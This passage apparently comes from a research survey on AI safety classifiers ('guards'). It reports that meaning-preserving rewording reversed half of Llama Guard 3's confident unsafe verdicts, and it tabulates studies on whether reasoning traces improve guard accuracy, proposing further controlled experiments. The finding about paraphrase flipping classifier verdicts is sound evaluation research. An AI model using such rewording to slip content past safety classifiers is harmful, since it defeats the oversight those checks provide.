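A guard can also make the opposite mistake and flip its verdict when nothing important has changed. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that rewording texts without changing their meaning reversed half of the confident "unsafe" verdicts from the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. Each pair therefore needs a third version, such as "after a court ordered me to keep away", that rewords the original and should get the same verdict. Useful reasoning should increase correct flips without increasing flips on the reworded version, and removing the decisive step should undo the improvement.

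### What researchers have already run

Most of the published work on guards covers the first three versions. *DynaGuard* (2025), for example, trained Qwen3-4B with and without reasoning data and found a higher F1 with it. Work on the altered versions comes almost entirely from other fields:

| Part of the study | On safety classifiers | On other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Label only and reasoning on | Na; Sreedhar and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; Wen and colleagues; *DynaGuard* | Zhu, Xu and colleagues |
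| Same weights, reasoning off | Sreedhar and colleagues; Chegini and colleagues | Jedidi and colleagues |
| Swapped rationales | None known | *Beyond Semantics*; *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* |
| Filler of equal length | None known | Zhu, Xu and colleagues |
| Decisive step removed | None known | None known |
| Correct but clumsy | None known | None known |
| Ratings linked to gains | None known | Hase and colleagues |
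| Minimal pairs | Saha and colleagues | – |

Nobody has run either version of the experiment, though Bhambri and colleagues have come close. Their false traces contain a wrong step, which could mislead a model more than a missing step would. Their poorly rated R1 traces are also much longer than the well-rated ones.

Sreedhar and colleagues ran three of the seven versions, training each guard only once, while Na ran only two and trained each guard three times. Na has released code and models, so another group could extend that comparison. Swapped rationales would be the easiest version to add, since they only require shuffling the existing rationales among items with the same labels.
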